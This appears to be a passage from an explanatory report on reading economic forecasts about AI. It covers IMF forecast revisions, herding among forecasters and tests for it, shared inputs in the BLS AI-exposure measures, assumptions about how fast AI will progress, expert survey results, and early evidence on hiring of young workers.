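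The forecast for global growth in 2026 barely changed, moving from 3.0% in April 2025 to 3.1% in October 2026, the same eighteen months as in the calculation above. A world forecast should move less than a single country's because gains in some places offset losses in others, and here they did so on a large scale. Xinhua's *IMF edges up 2026 global growth forecast to 3.1 pct* (2026) reported that the IMF had downgraded about 47% of economies even as it raised the global forecast. The IMF cut Saudi Arabia's forecast by 5 percentage points in three months, to a contraction of 3.3%. A finance ministry that assumed its own country's outlook was as stable as the global forecast could have been badly wrong.

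#### Tariffs

The tariffs caused the largest single revision in the table, which cut the 2025 growth forecast by half a percentage point. By October 2025 the IMF had reversed most of that cut, though its forecasts were still below those from before the change in US policy (IMF, *World Economic Outlook, October 2025*).

Part of the April cut was always likely to be temporary because the IMF's convention is to assume that current trade policies are permanent, even where governments have called them temporary, as it did in its *World Economic Outlook Update* (January 2026). If most people expect a government to bargain its tariffs down, they can predict an upgrade, and the IMF's economists may predict it too. A predictable revision breaks the rule for an efficient forecast, but only because the forecast is partly a projection based on assumed policy. A reader can improve on it by replacing the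 assumption.

#### War

The war that began on 28 February 2026 is the best-documented cause, because the IMF estimated what it would have forecast without it. That forecast was 3.4% growth in 2026, according to Xinhua's *IMF lowers global growth forecast for 2026 to 3.1 pct* (2026). The change from 3.3% in January to 3.1% in April therefore combined a 0.1-point upgrade with a 0.3-point reduction due to the war. The IMF (2026) attributed the planned upgrade to the technology boom, calmer trade policy, government spending and easy financing.

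In July the IMF cut its forecast for 2026 by 0.1 points and raised its forecast for 2027 by 0.2, calling the path a "V-shaped recovery" (IMF, *Press Briefing Transcript*, 2026). This was unusual. Hadzi-Vaskov and colleagues found that the IMF normally revises its forecasts for the current year and the next in the same direction, as if shocks will last. This time its economists treated the war as a passing shock and expected AI demand to continue.

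That judgement depends on the October 2026 forecasts' assumption that the Strait of Hormuz, which carried about a quarter of the world's seaborne oil trade before the war, will reopen in March 2027. A reader who thinks a later reopening is much more likely than an earlier one should expect the next revision to the 2027 forecasts to be downward, whatever the IMF's record on efficiency.

#### AI investment

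The effect of AI is the hardest of the three to isolate. In October 2025, the IMF doubted that the AI boom could make up for the tariffs in the near term, according to Axios' *The global economy is still on a path to slower growth* (2025). Three months later, it revised its forecast by 0.2 points and reversed its policy message, writing that technology investment and other supports were offsetting the damage from trade policy.

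AI may not have caused much of even that small revision. The IMF estimated that technology spending had added about 0.3 points to annualised US growth in the first three quarters of 2025. But it attributed its upgraded forecast for US growth in 2026 to unexpectedly high GDP in the third quarter and a rebound from a government shutdown, and its upgrade for China to lower US tariffs and stimulus. AI can therefore help explain the level of a forecast without explaining much of the latest change in it.

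The attribution was more direct in October 2026, when Lawder (2026), in *AI investment props up global growth, but war and debt threaten outlook*, reported that the improvement was largely due to spending on AI infrastructure, with large upgrades for countries that supply the hardware, such as South Korea, Malaysia, Mexico and Thailand. The 2026 forecast had improved by 0.1 points since July, about the smallest change that would show after rounding. The IMF also put the net effect of closing the strait at about 0.3 points. Adding that back to the 2026 forecast gives 3.4%, the same as the IMF's April estimate of growth without the war, so any extra boost from AI over those six months is too small to see in the published world totals.

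IMF economists have tended to overreact to good news such as the upgrades for hardware exporters. If the average pattern holds, a country whose 2027 forecast rose by one percentage point in a year should plan on an increase of about 0.6 points. For the world, where the 2027 forecast rose from 3.2% to 3.4% between October 2025 and October 2026, the same correction gives 3.3%.

These upgrades also come from spending on chips and data centres, which raises GDP whether or not AI makes anyone more productive. So they are not evidence for the IMF's separate estimate that AI could add half a point a year to growth over a decade. If the productivity gains disappoint, the investment could fall too. In one IMF scenario, a moderate fall in AI share prices and tighter credit would lower world growth in 2026 by 0.4 points, more than either the tariffs or the war took off the IMF's forecast for that year.

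## Judging whether agreeing forecasts are independent

If the IMF, the OECD and five banks all expect AI to raise growth, a finance minister may trust that forecast more than if the IMF alone had published it. How much more the minister should trust it depends on why the forecasters agree. They may have seen the same evidence, such as GDP releases and company accounts. They may use the same methods or inputs, such as a single database of what workers do. Or they may copy one another to protect their reputations.

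In all three cases, forecasters who agree are likely to be wrong together. In their April forecasts for the following year, private forecasters and the IMF each missed nearly all of the 153 recessions that An and colleagues counted, so both must have missed at least 142 of the same ones. A government that checked the IMF's forecast against the private average would have learned almost nothing more about the risk of recession.

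### How many forecasts a group is worth

A simple formula converts a group of similar forecasts into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of forecasts and r is the average correlation between their errors. The formula comes from the variance of an average. If each forecast's error has variance σ², the average of n independent forecasts has error variance σ² ÷ n. Correlated errors multiply this variance by 1 + (n − 1) × r, as if there were fewer independent forecasts.

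Five forecasts with an average correlation of 0.7 are worth about as much as 1.3 independent ones, since 5 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.7) ≈ 1.3. Adding more forecasts that are just as correlated barely raises that number.

| Average error correlation | Five forecasts are worth | Twenty are worth | The most any number can be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 20 | no limit |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
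| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The average of five forecasts, each with an RMSE of 1.8 percentage points, would have an RMSE of 0.8 if their errors were independent, but about 1.6 if each pair of errors had a correlation of 0.7.

The correlation has to be between the forecasters' errors, because two accurate forecasters working independently would still publish nearly the same numbers every year. The formula also leaves out bias. If every forecaster is half a point too optimistic, the average will be too, however many forecasters there are. Errors in forecasts of AI's effect on jobs in 2030 can't be measured yet, so an analyst has to guess their correlation from how the forecasters worked.

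### Why forecasters copy each other or stand out

Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006), in *The strategy of professional forecasting*, showed how concern for reputation can lead to herding. In their model, an honest forecaster combines private evidence with the view that everyone shares:

honest forecast = w × private evidence + (1 − w) × shared view

The weight w is higher when the private evidence is more reliable. If the shared view is that growth will be 2%, an economist's own evidence points to 4%, and the two are equally reliable, the honest forecast is 3%.

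Clients will later judge the economist by how close the economist's private evidence was to the outcome. The economist's best guess of the outcome is 3%, so the economist wants clients to think the evidence pointed to 3%. An honest forecaster with evidence pointing to 3% would publish 2.5%, so the economist publishes 2.5% instead of 3%.

Shading forecasts towards the shared view only works on clients who take forecasts at face value. Ottaviani and Sørensen found that once clients expect the shading, this bias disappears, but forecasts become less precise because forecasters can't credibly reveal all they know.

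A contest that only the most accurate forecaster can win has the opposite effect. If growth turns out close to the shared view, many forecasters will have been right and the economist will have to share the prize. The economist therefore has an incentive to give the private evidence extra weight and publish a forecast above 3%.

Forecasts may differ even if no forecaster has private evidence. In *Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Laster, Bennett and Geoum (1999) assumed that forecasters agree on the probability of every outcome, but that some of their income depends on the publicity from being right when others are wrong. Suppose 100 forecasters all see a 40% chance of 2% growth, a 25% chance each of 1% and 3%, and a 10% chance of zero. If their income depends only on publicity, 40 of them will forecast 2%, 25 will forecast 1%, 25 will forecast 3%, and 10 will forecast zero. Those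 ten think they are 90% likely to be wrong, but if they are right, each will share the publicity with only nine others. An outsider would see wide disagreement, even though all 100 forecasters agree on the probabilities.

The evidence fits this account reasonably well. In twenty years of forecasts from Blue Chip Economic Indicators, a US survey, Laster and colleagues found that forecasters at banks and industrial companies stayed closest to the average, while independent forecasters, who gain most from publicity, strayed furthest. The average was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster, so straying from it usually made a forecast less accurate.

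The IMF and OECD don't depend on winning clients in this way. Their economists are probably under pressure to agree with other forecasters, since those at the IMF have to justify a forecast that differs.

### A test for herding

In 2006, Dan Bernhardt, Murillo Campello and Edward Kutsoati published a test that many later studies have used. An honest forecaster should be too high about as often as too low, whatever other people forecast. An economist who believes in 3% but publishes 2.5% to be nearer an average of 2% will be too low more often than too high. Zimmermann (2012), in a doctoral thesis on forecasters, applied the test in these steps:

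1. For each forecast, find the average forecast from the month before, which the forecaster could have known.
2. Separate the forecasts above that average from those below it.
3. Calculate what share of the forecasts above the average turned out too high.
4. Calculate what share of the forecasts below the average turned out too low.
5. Average the two shares to get the statistic S.

If S is 0.5, there is no sign of herding. A lower value suggests herding, and a higher one suggests anti-herding, where forecasters exaggerate their differences from others. The next table shows eight invented growth forecasts, in per cent, by one economist.

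| Year | Earlier average | Forecast | Outcome | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.3 | 2.9 | Above | Too low |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 | Above | Too low |
| 3 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | Above | Too high |
| 4 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 2.2 | Above | Too low |
| 5 | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.2 | Below | Too high |
| 6 | 2.4 | 2.1 | 1.6 | Below | Too high |
| 7 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 1.9 | Below | Too low |
| 8 | 2.0 | 1.8 | 1.1 | Below | Too high |

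One of the four forecasts above the average was too high, and one of the four below it was too low. S is therefore (0.25 + 0.25) ÷ 2 = 0.25, which suggests herding. In the other six years, the economist was right to differ from the average but didn't go far enough.

Eight forecasts are too few to be sure. If there is no herding, the standard error of S is:

¼ × √(1 ÷ number above + 1 ÷ number below) = ¼ × √(¼ + ¼) ≈ 0.18

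The result is 1.4 standard errors from 0.5, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in six. With eighty forecasts split in the same proportions, the gap would be 4.5 standard errors, which chance alone would very rarely produce.

Shocks have little effect on the test's result. An unexpected recession, for example, makes most forecasts too high, which raises the first share and lowers the second, so their average barely changes.

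### What studies of herding have found

Most recent studies have found anti-herding. Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2012), in *Herding Behavior of Business Cycle Forecasters in Times of Economic Crises*, tested 226,851 growth forecasts by 1,604 private forecasters in 45 countries. They found anti-herding in 20 countries and herding in 9 for current-year forecasts, and anti-herding in 31 and herding in 5 for next-year forecasts. The test statistic S was about 0.60 at both horizons in Japan, and 0.43 for the current year and 0.42 for the next in Estonia.

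Most of the countries with herding were emerging economies, including Argentina, Mexico and Turkey, and Rülke and colleagues linked this to economic crises. They used an index that counts how many of six kinds of crisis, such as a banking crisis or a currency crash, a country has in a year. S was about 0.57 in normal times and fell by about 0.07 for each kind of crisis, so two kinds in the same year would be enough to turn anti-herding into herding. When Rülke, Silgoner and Wörz (2016) published the study in a journal, as *Herding behavior of business cycle forecasters*, they made the milder claim that there was "some evidence" that forecasters exaggerate their differences less when uncertainty is high.

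#### Do private forecasters follow the IMF and OECD?

*Do private sector forecasters chase after IMF or OECD forecasts?* (Frenkel, Rülke and Zimmermann, 2013) reports that private forecasters in the G7 countries seem to move their forecasts away from those of both institutions. An earlier version in Zimmermann's thesis covers growth, inflation, government budgets and current accounts up to 2010. S was 0.60 for 17,736 current-year forecasts compared with the IMF's, and 0.57 for 15,659 compared with the OECD's. The effect weakened as the official forecasts aged, with S for the IMF falling to 0.56 by the third month. The largest exception was private forecasts of French inflation, which herded towards the OECD's (S = 0.36).

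In *Comparing the Information Contents of IMF and OECD Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Takagi and Kucur (2008) measured how far the average private forecast moved towards the IMF's in the first survey after the IMF published, using data on 33 countries from 1994 to 2003. In the G7, the average hardly moved. In twelve other European countries, it moved 11% to 13% of the way to the IMF's forecast for next year's growth, and in Latin America it moved about a third of the way.

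Private forecasters may rely more on the IMF where other information is scarce. That would be sensible learning rather than herding, but it would still make their forecasts less independent of the IMF's. If a Latin American finance ministry treats the private average as confirmation of the IMF's forecast, it is partly counting the IMF's forecast twice.

Takagi and Kucur also reported strong evidence of herding among private forecasters, because the average forecast tended to keep moving in the same direction from one survey to the next. This evidence is weaker than it seems, since the average would behave the same way if each forecaster responded slowly to news without looking at anyone else's forecast.

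#### Why the tests may be wrong

*Do macro-forecasters herd?* (Clements, 2018) lists twenty earlier studies. Seven found herding, ten found anti-herding, two found both and one found neither. Clements argued that simple noise could explain many of these results.

Suppose a forecaster never looks at other forecasts but uses a model that adds random errors. When the error is positive, the forecast is more likely to be above the average and more likely to be too high. This pushes S above 0.5, which looks like anti-herding. Another common test checks whether forecasters who were above the average later revise downwards. A random error usually disappears from the next forecast, so the same forecaster seems to herd on this test.

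Clements found this contradiction in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. For inflation, S was above 0.5 for more than 80% of forecasters, while the test based on revisions suggested that about 60% of them herded. A third test, which this kind of noise doesn't affect, found little herding or anti-herding. He concluded that the evidence for either was "far from compelling".

I find this a persuasive explanation of S values above 0.5, including most of those for the G7. It works less well for values below 0.5, because noise pushes S up, so the herding in some emerging economies is harder to dismiss. In rich countries, copying probably explains little of the agreement between forecasters, so shared evidence and shared methods are the most likely causes.

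### Five sources on AI exposure

Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati's test needs known outcomes, so nobody can run it yet on forecasts of AI's effect on jobs in 2030. But an analyst can already check whether those forecasts share inputs. The exposure categories the BLS published in August 2026 are a good example because its statisticians documented them unusually well.

They combined five sources. Three estimate what AI could do in each occupation: the index by Felten, Raj and Seamans, and studies by Eloundou and colleagues and by Eisfeldt and colleagues. The other two measure how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. All five use O*NET, a US government database of the abilities, tasks and activities involved in each occupation.

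| Source | What it measures | O*NET data | Who or what made the judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felten, Raj and Seamans | Whether ten AI applications relate to human abilities | Abilities | Online survey respondents |
| Eloundou and colleagues | Whether a language model could at least halve the time a task takes | Tasks | Experts and GPT-4 |
| Eisfeldt and colleagues | The same | Tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
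| Anthropic | Use of Claude for work | Tasks | Claude |
| Microsoft | Use of Copilot | Work activities | GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 |

The sources share a database, and three of the five also depend on the work of one team, Eloundou and colleagues. Eisfeldt and colleagues reused that team's framework and had a different model apply it. Anthropic's measure counts a task only if the team's ratings imply that AI could make it more efficient, so it would exclude any task those ratings wrongly ruled out, even if thousands of people were using Claude for it.

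This overlap matters more because of how the BLS combined the sources. It ranked occupations from 0 to 1 within each source, then took one median of the three theoretical ranks and another of the two usage ranks. An algorithm then sorted the occupations into four categories, from low to very high exposure.

Suppose the two studies with the same framework rank an occupation at 0.80 and 0.84. The median of all three studies is 0.80 if Felten, Raj and Seamans rank it at 0.30, and 0.84 if they rank it at 0.95. When the two related studies agree this closely, the third can hardly change the median.

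Some of the agreement also comes from how the BLS filled in missing ranks. It predicted 211 of the 4,155 possible ranks, affecting 75 occupations, from the other sources and the occupation's broad group.

If the five sources' errors had an average correlation of 0.7, the sources would be equivalent to about 1.3 independent ones. A more generous guess is a correlation of 0.8 between the three linked sources and 0.4 between all other pairs. That averages 0.52 over the ten pairs and makes the five equivalent to about 1.6 independent sources. These numbers are only illustrations. Nobody knows the true exposure of any occupation, so the correlations can't be measured, and the calculation assumes a plain average, while the BLS used medians.

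All five sources also treat an occupation as a set of separate tasks, abilities or activities. The BLS warns that none of them allows for bottlenecks, where one thing AI can't do holds up the rest of the work. If bottlenecks are common, all five could overstate what AI can do in the same occupations.

### Other estimates that use the same database

The IMF's 40% estimate uses Felten, Raj and Seamans' index, so it also depends on O*NET. Treating the BLS categories as confirmation of the IMF's estimate counts that index twice.

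Frey and Osborne also used O*NET for their 47% estimate. The later estimates of 9% and 14% depend on it indirectly because they reuse Frey and Osborne's judgements. Estimates that share a database can still differ widely, as these do, but an error in O*NET could affect all of them.

Even five independent sources on AI exposure wouldn't amount to a forecast of job losses, because a highly exposed occupation may still be expected to grow. TechInformed reported that the BLS put 206 occupations in its highest exposure category. They include customer service representatives, whose number the BLS expects to fall, and web developers, whose number it expects to grow by nearly 4% by 2035.

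### Questions to ask when forecasts agree

An analyst can find most shared inputs by reading the method notes with a few questions in mind:

- Which data did each issuer start from, and who collected them?
- Did any issuer use another's ratings, probabilities or forecasts?
- Who or what made the judgements, and under whose instructions?
- What date does the evidence about AI's abilities come from?
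- Could the issuer have seen the other numbers before publishing?
- What would the issuer gain by matching the others, or by standing out?
- Which single mistake would make all of the forecasts wrong?

Estimates that share a source can still be right, but they should count as roughly one estimate. Agreement is much better evidence when forecasters are likely to make different mistakes. For example, the World Economic Forum relies on company surveys and the BLS on its own model of the US economy. Companies might exaggerate their plans to automate, and the BLS might rely too much on past trends, but neither mistake would cause the other.

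Both groups expect the largest losses in clerical work, where the BLS projects 752,100 fewer jobs by 2035. The two forecasts aren't fully independent, because both groups knew clerical jobs were already declining. Still, their agreement is more useful to a minister deciding whom to retrain than another exposure study that uses O*NET.

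## Checking what a forecast assumes about the speed of AI progress

Forecasters with different data and methods can make the same error if they all assume that AI will advance slowly. Few issuers mention this assumption next to the headline number. A reader can check for it by imagining an extreme case, such as AI that can do every desk job by 2030, and asking how the issuer's method would change the number. If the number would stay the same, as the IMF's 40% exposure estimate would, it isn't evidence about that case.

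The assumptions are usually in a technical note or a list near the front of the publication. Useful questions include:

- What does the method hold fixed?
- Does AI affect the main forecast, or does it appear only in a list of risks?
- Is the assumption about what AI can do, or about how many people and companies use it?
- When did the forecasters stop taking in new information?

### A projection that can't show mass unemployment

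Besides full employment in 2035, which ties the number of jobs to the size of the labour force, BLS statisticians assume that productivity and technology will advance at about their historical pace. The two assumptions together decide what AI can do to the total:

output = jobs × output per job

The BLS says that faster productivity growth would not change its employment projections if the growth were uniform across industries. It projects 3.5% more jobs in 2035 than in 2025. If output per job grew by 1.5% a year, total output would rise by about 20% over the decade. If AI doubled that rate to 3%, output would rise by about 39%, but the projected number of jobs would still rise by 3.5%.

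If AI raised productivity more in some industries than in others, the method could show jobs moving between them, but the BLS has no data on such differences and decided that guessing them would be "highly speculative". It does adjust individual occupations for AI, but its job counts have to add up to a total that AI doesn't affect, so any jobs that AI removes from one occupation reappear in others. The projected loss of 752,100 office jobs is therefore some evidence about who will need retraining, but we can't infer from the projected overall gain of 5.9 million jobs that there will be enough work for them.

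The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumes that technology will not advance much faster than it has historically. It says this assumption has generally held up, partly because employers and workers take time to fit new technology into their work. The assumption is a reasonable choice for a statistical agency, but the BLS acknowledges that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology does advance much faster.

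### What the budget office, the IMF and the OECD assume

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) includes AI in its main forecast. Its economists expect productivity to grow faster as more people use generative AI, while an ageing population holds back the labour supply (CBO, 2026). The think tank AEI put the AI boost at 0.1 percentage points for 2026 to 2036, which would make the economy about 1% larger after ten years if this is an annual rate. The CBO expects the economy to grow 1.8% a year, or about 20% over a decade, compared with the Trump administration's forecast of 3.0% a year, or about 34%.

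According to its January update (CBO, 2026), the budget office finalised these numbers on 3 December 2025 and aims for the middle of the range of likely outcomes. A scenario its economists consider possible but unlikely therefore has little effect on the forecast.

The IMF makes one assumption about spending on AI and another about how AI affects productivity. *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the IMF's October 2026 forecasts assume the boom in demand for AI will moderate. That gives readers much less to check than the oil price assumption in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026), which is $95.74 a barrel for 2026. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* (2026) left faster productivity gains from AI out of its main forecast and listed them among the "upside possibilities". In January the IMF had estimated that these gains could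 add 0.1 to 0.8 percentage points a year to medium-term growth, depending on how quickly AI was adopted, according to AL24 News' *IMF Forecasts Steady 2026 Growth as AI Offsets Trade Headwinds*. Georgieva's half a point is near the middle of that range.

In its latest outlook, published on 4 December 2026, the OECD raised its forecast of world growth in 2026 from 2.9% to 3.2%, partly because of AI investment, and forecast 3.3% for each of the next two years. According to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026), the OECD thinks AI could raise growth by more than it currently projects. It estimated that AI would add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if people used it more widely and intensively.

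| Issuer | AI's addition to annual growth | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| CBO, February 2026 | 0.1 points | In the main forecast |
| IMF, January 2026 | 0.1 to 0.8 points | As a possible gain on top of the forecast |
| OECD, December 2026 | 0.2 to 0.6 points | As a possible gain if use of AI spreads |

These estimates aren't fully comparable, because the CBO's and the OECD's are for productivity and the IMF's is for overall growth. Still, the top of the IMF's range is eight times the CBO's figure. A finance ministry's budget would look very different depending on which institution's AI assumption it copied.

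AI can also appear in an outlook as a risk. The News International's *OECD flags two major threats to the world’s economy* (2026) described an OECD scenario in which an AI-driven stock market crash and persistently high energy prices reduce world growth in 2027 by 0.7 points. This scenario is about investors losing confidence. It has little bearing on whether AI will be able to do people's jobs, because AI could advance quickly even in a year when its investors lost money.

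Both the IMF and the World Bank have studied larger effects separately from their headline forecasts, so a minister who reads only those forecasts would miss this work. The IMF's *Global Economic and Financial Implications of AI* came out of a workshop and a scenario-planning exercise. The World Bank (2026) published an "illustrative scenario" in which AI's productivity gains significantly change the path of world growth.

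### A survey that separates AI progress from its effects

A growth forecast that includes AI combines a guess about what AI will be able to do with a guess about how that will affect the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) asked about the two separately. Between October 2025 and February 2026, the team surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the US public. The survey took eight hours on average, and the team paid economists and AI experts $100 an hour.

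Respondents first forecast the US economy given everything they believed. They then gave probabilities for three descriptions of AI in 2030 and made a conditional forecast for each, meaning a forecast of what would happen if that description came true:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
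- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It outperforms every freelance software engineer, paralegal and clerical worker, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The descriptions cover what AI can do, not how many companies use it. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person.

On average, economists gave slow progress a 39% chance, moderate progress 47% and rapid progress 14%. Superforecasters gave rapid progress 13%, and the public gave it 18%. The next table shows the median forecasts for growth in 2045–49 and for labour force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one) in 2050. Participation was 62.6% at the start of 2025.

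| Group | Growth, all things considered | Growth if AI progress is rapid | Participation, all things considered | Participation if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

The economists also expected 2.5% growth for 2025–29. Karger and colleagues compared this with baselines from government agencies and private forecasters, which were typically 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run, though the two long-run forecasts they plot are lower, at 1.3% and 1.6%. The economists were more optimistic than most official forecasters, but 2.5% is close to the 2.4% the US economy averaged in 2021–25.

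#### How a median hides the rapid scenario

The median forecast of 2.5% growth doesn't show how much growth economists expect if AI progresses rapidly. Suppose an economist ranks 100 equally likely futures from lowest growth to highest, and the 14 with rapid AI progress are all at the top. The median is the middle of the ranking, so it is the same whether growth in those 14 is 3.5% or 10%. Someone who saw only the 2.5% would conclude that economists expect AI to change little, even if they expect rapid progress to raise growth a lot.

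An average forecast would rise only slightly if economists thought rapid AI progress was more likely. If growth is 3.5% in the rapid scenario and 2.5% overall, it must be about 2.3% otherwise. Doubling the chance of rapid progress from 14% to 28% would then raise the average to only about 2.7%. This calculation is rough because it treats the survey's medians as averages, but it shows that economists could become much more worried or hopeful about AI without visibly changing their headline forecast.

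The gap between scenarios looks larger when counted in people. For 2030, Karger and colleagues report a gap of 2.2 percentage points in labor force participation between slow and rapid progress. The United States has about 270 million people aged 16 and over, so the gap is about 5.9 million workers, as many as the jobs the BLS expects the economy to add by 2035. For 2050, the gap is 4.2 points, or about 11 million people, which the team rounded down to 10 million.

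Most of these people would not count as unemployed, because they would have stopped looking for work and left the labour force. Even with rapid progress, economists expected an unemployment rate of only about 6%. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, had suggested that AI could push it to 10–20% within five years. A government that watched only the unemployment rate could miss much of the change.

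Economists were also unsure what rapid AI progress would do to the economy. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, reports that their typical 80% range in that scenario was 1.0% to 7.0% a year for growth and 45.5% to 61% for labour force participation. Growth of 1.0% would be lower than the CBO expects without rapid progress. Some economists wrote that social unrest or many people leaving work could slow the economy.

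The CBO's participation forecast for 2050 is 62.2%, well above all of these, but AI explains only part of the difference. Even with slow AI progress, the economists expected 59.2%, three points lower, so they must also disagree with the CBO about ageing, immigration or other trends. A reader who attributed the whole gap between 62.2% and 55% to AI would overstate AI's effect by nearly three-quarters.

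#### How much weight the survey can bear

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 economists and AI experts, and 147 (about 3%) completed the survey. People willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts may differ from those who aren't. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two were from the group of Nobel laureates and other well-known economists. They reweighted the answers by experience and continent, which changed the results little, but reweighting can't correct for differences in interest or opinion.

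Karger and colleagues found that, in long-run forecasts, experts disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would come. The economist Tom Cunningham had argued the opposite, that forecasters mostly agree about the economics and differ over whether such AI will arrive. So an issuer that states its assumption about AI's abilities also needs to state how quickly it expects companies to use them and what it expects to happen to workers.

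### How well forecasters have predicted AI progress

The 14% is itself a forecast, and there is some evidence of how accurate people who make such forecasts have been. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which subject experts and superforecasters predicted AI's scores on several tests. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the predictions that had come due. The percentages are the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

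| Outcome by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups underestimated AI, superforecasters by more. The superforecasters' numbers would imply about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes happening if the outcomes were unrelated, but the same improvements in language models raised all four scores. It is therefore fairer to count the errors as one large mistake than as four separate ones. The mistake was also about test scores, and a forecaster could be too cautious about those and still be right about GDP.

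Forecasters still expect the largest changes to come late. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The institute told respondents to assume that this would happen this century. Without that assumption, anyone who thinks it might happen after this century or never would give a later date.

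#### The Remote Labor Index

AI agents have improved at paid work much faster than those dates might suggest. The Remote Labor Index gives agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

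That rise covers almost exactly the period since the official and expert forecasts above were made. The CBO finalised its forecast a few weeks after the index first appeared, and Karger and colleagues stopped collecting answers in February 2026. In their slow scenario, AI does half of one-day freelance software jobs by 2030. The index also covers other kinds of freelance work, so its score doesn't show whether AI has reached that level. But a score of 41.3% with four years to go makes slow progress look less likely than the 39% chance economists gave it. The scenarios also include robots and scientific research, which the index doesn't measure.

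An AI agent that succeeds on 41.3% of projects still fails on most of them. A client who can't tell which results are good has to check them all, and the checking may cost more than the AI saves. The index also uses projects that someone has already separated from the rest of a business and described in writing, and much office work isn't like that. The index is therefore good evidence that the CBO's and the economists' information about AI's abilities is out of date, but weaker evidence about how many jobs AI will affect.

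### Early evidence on young workers

If AI were already replacing people, it would probably show first in hiring, because not filling a vacancy is easier than dismissing someone. New graduates would be affected before older workers. Researchers in several countries have looked for this pattern and found mixed results.

The strongest evidence of an effect on employment comes from US payroll data. In 2025 the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed groups. Their August 2026 update, *No Widespread Displacement*, found that the gap had grown to 19%. This gap can be larger than the share of exposed jobs lost, because it also reflects any growth in the comparison group. If employment rises from 100 to 110 in the comparison group and falls from 100 to 89 in the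 exposed group, the gap is 19%, but the exposed group has lost only 11% of its jobs.

The Banque de France found something similar in *Generative AI* (October 2026). French companies' permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in occupations exposed to AI since late 2022, but total employment had not discernibly fallen. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, according to Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (November 2026). Youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that something else was holding it back.

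The best reason for caution about the Stanford result is a Danish study by Humlum and Vestergaard, which Karger and colleagues summarise. It found a similar decline among young workers, but the decline wasn't strongly linked to whether a worker's own employer had adopted generative AI. If AI were the cause, companies that use it should have cut back the most. AI could still be the cause if companies stopped hiring because they expected it to improve, before they had adopted any.

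The OECD's *The employment impact of AI*, based on surveys of employers and workers in 14 countries, reports that few companies said AI played a major role in staff cuts and most didn't expect such cuts soon. The risk of cuts appeared larger for early-career and low-skilled workers and at large employers. Companies may be reluctant to blame AI for dismissals in a survey, although some might blame it to make ordinary cost-cutting look modern.

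The studies suggest that young people's chances in some exposed occupations have probably worsened, that AI is a plausible but unproven cause, and that any effect on total employment is too small to detect. This fits the official outlooks, but it would also fit the first years of a much larger change, because a company that hires fewer beginners each year takes a long time to shrink. A minister who wants early warning should therefore follow hiring by age and occupation more closely than total employment.

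### The case that adoption will be gradual

The economists in Karger and colleagues' survey gave a 61% chance to moderate or rapid AI progress but still expected ordinary growth. Their most common reason was that new technology takes time to spread. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to have a measurable effect on productivity. The economists also mentioned shortages of energy and chips, and the years it takes to build data centres.

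The BLS similarly argues that an occupation combines many tasks, so AI that does some of them well may change the work without eliminating the job. Rapid improvement in one sector also has a limited effect on the whole economy. If AI made legal research almost free but had no effect on nursing, spending would shift towards nursing, and growth would increasingly depend on the work that AI hadn't improved.

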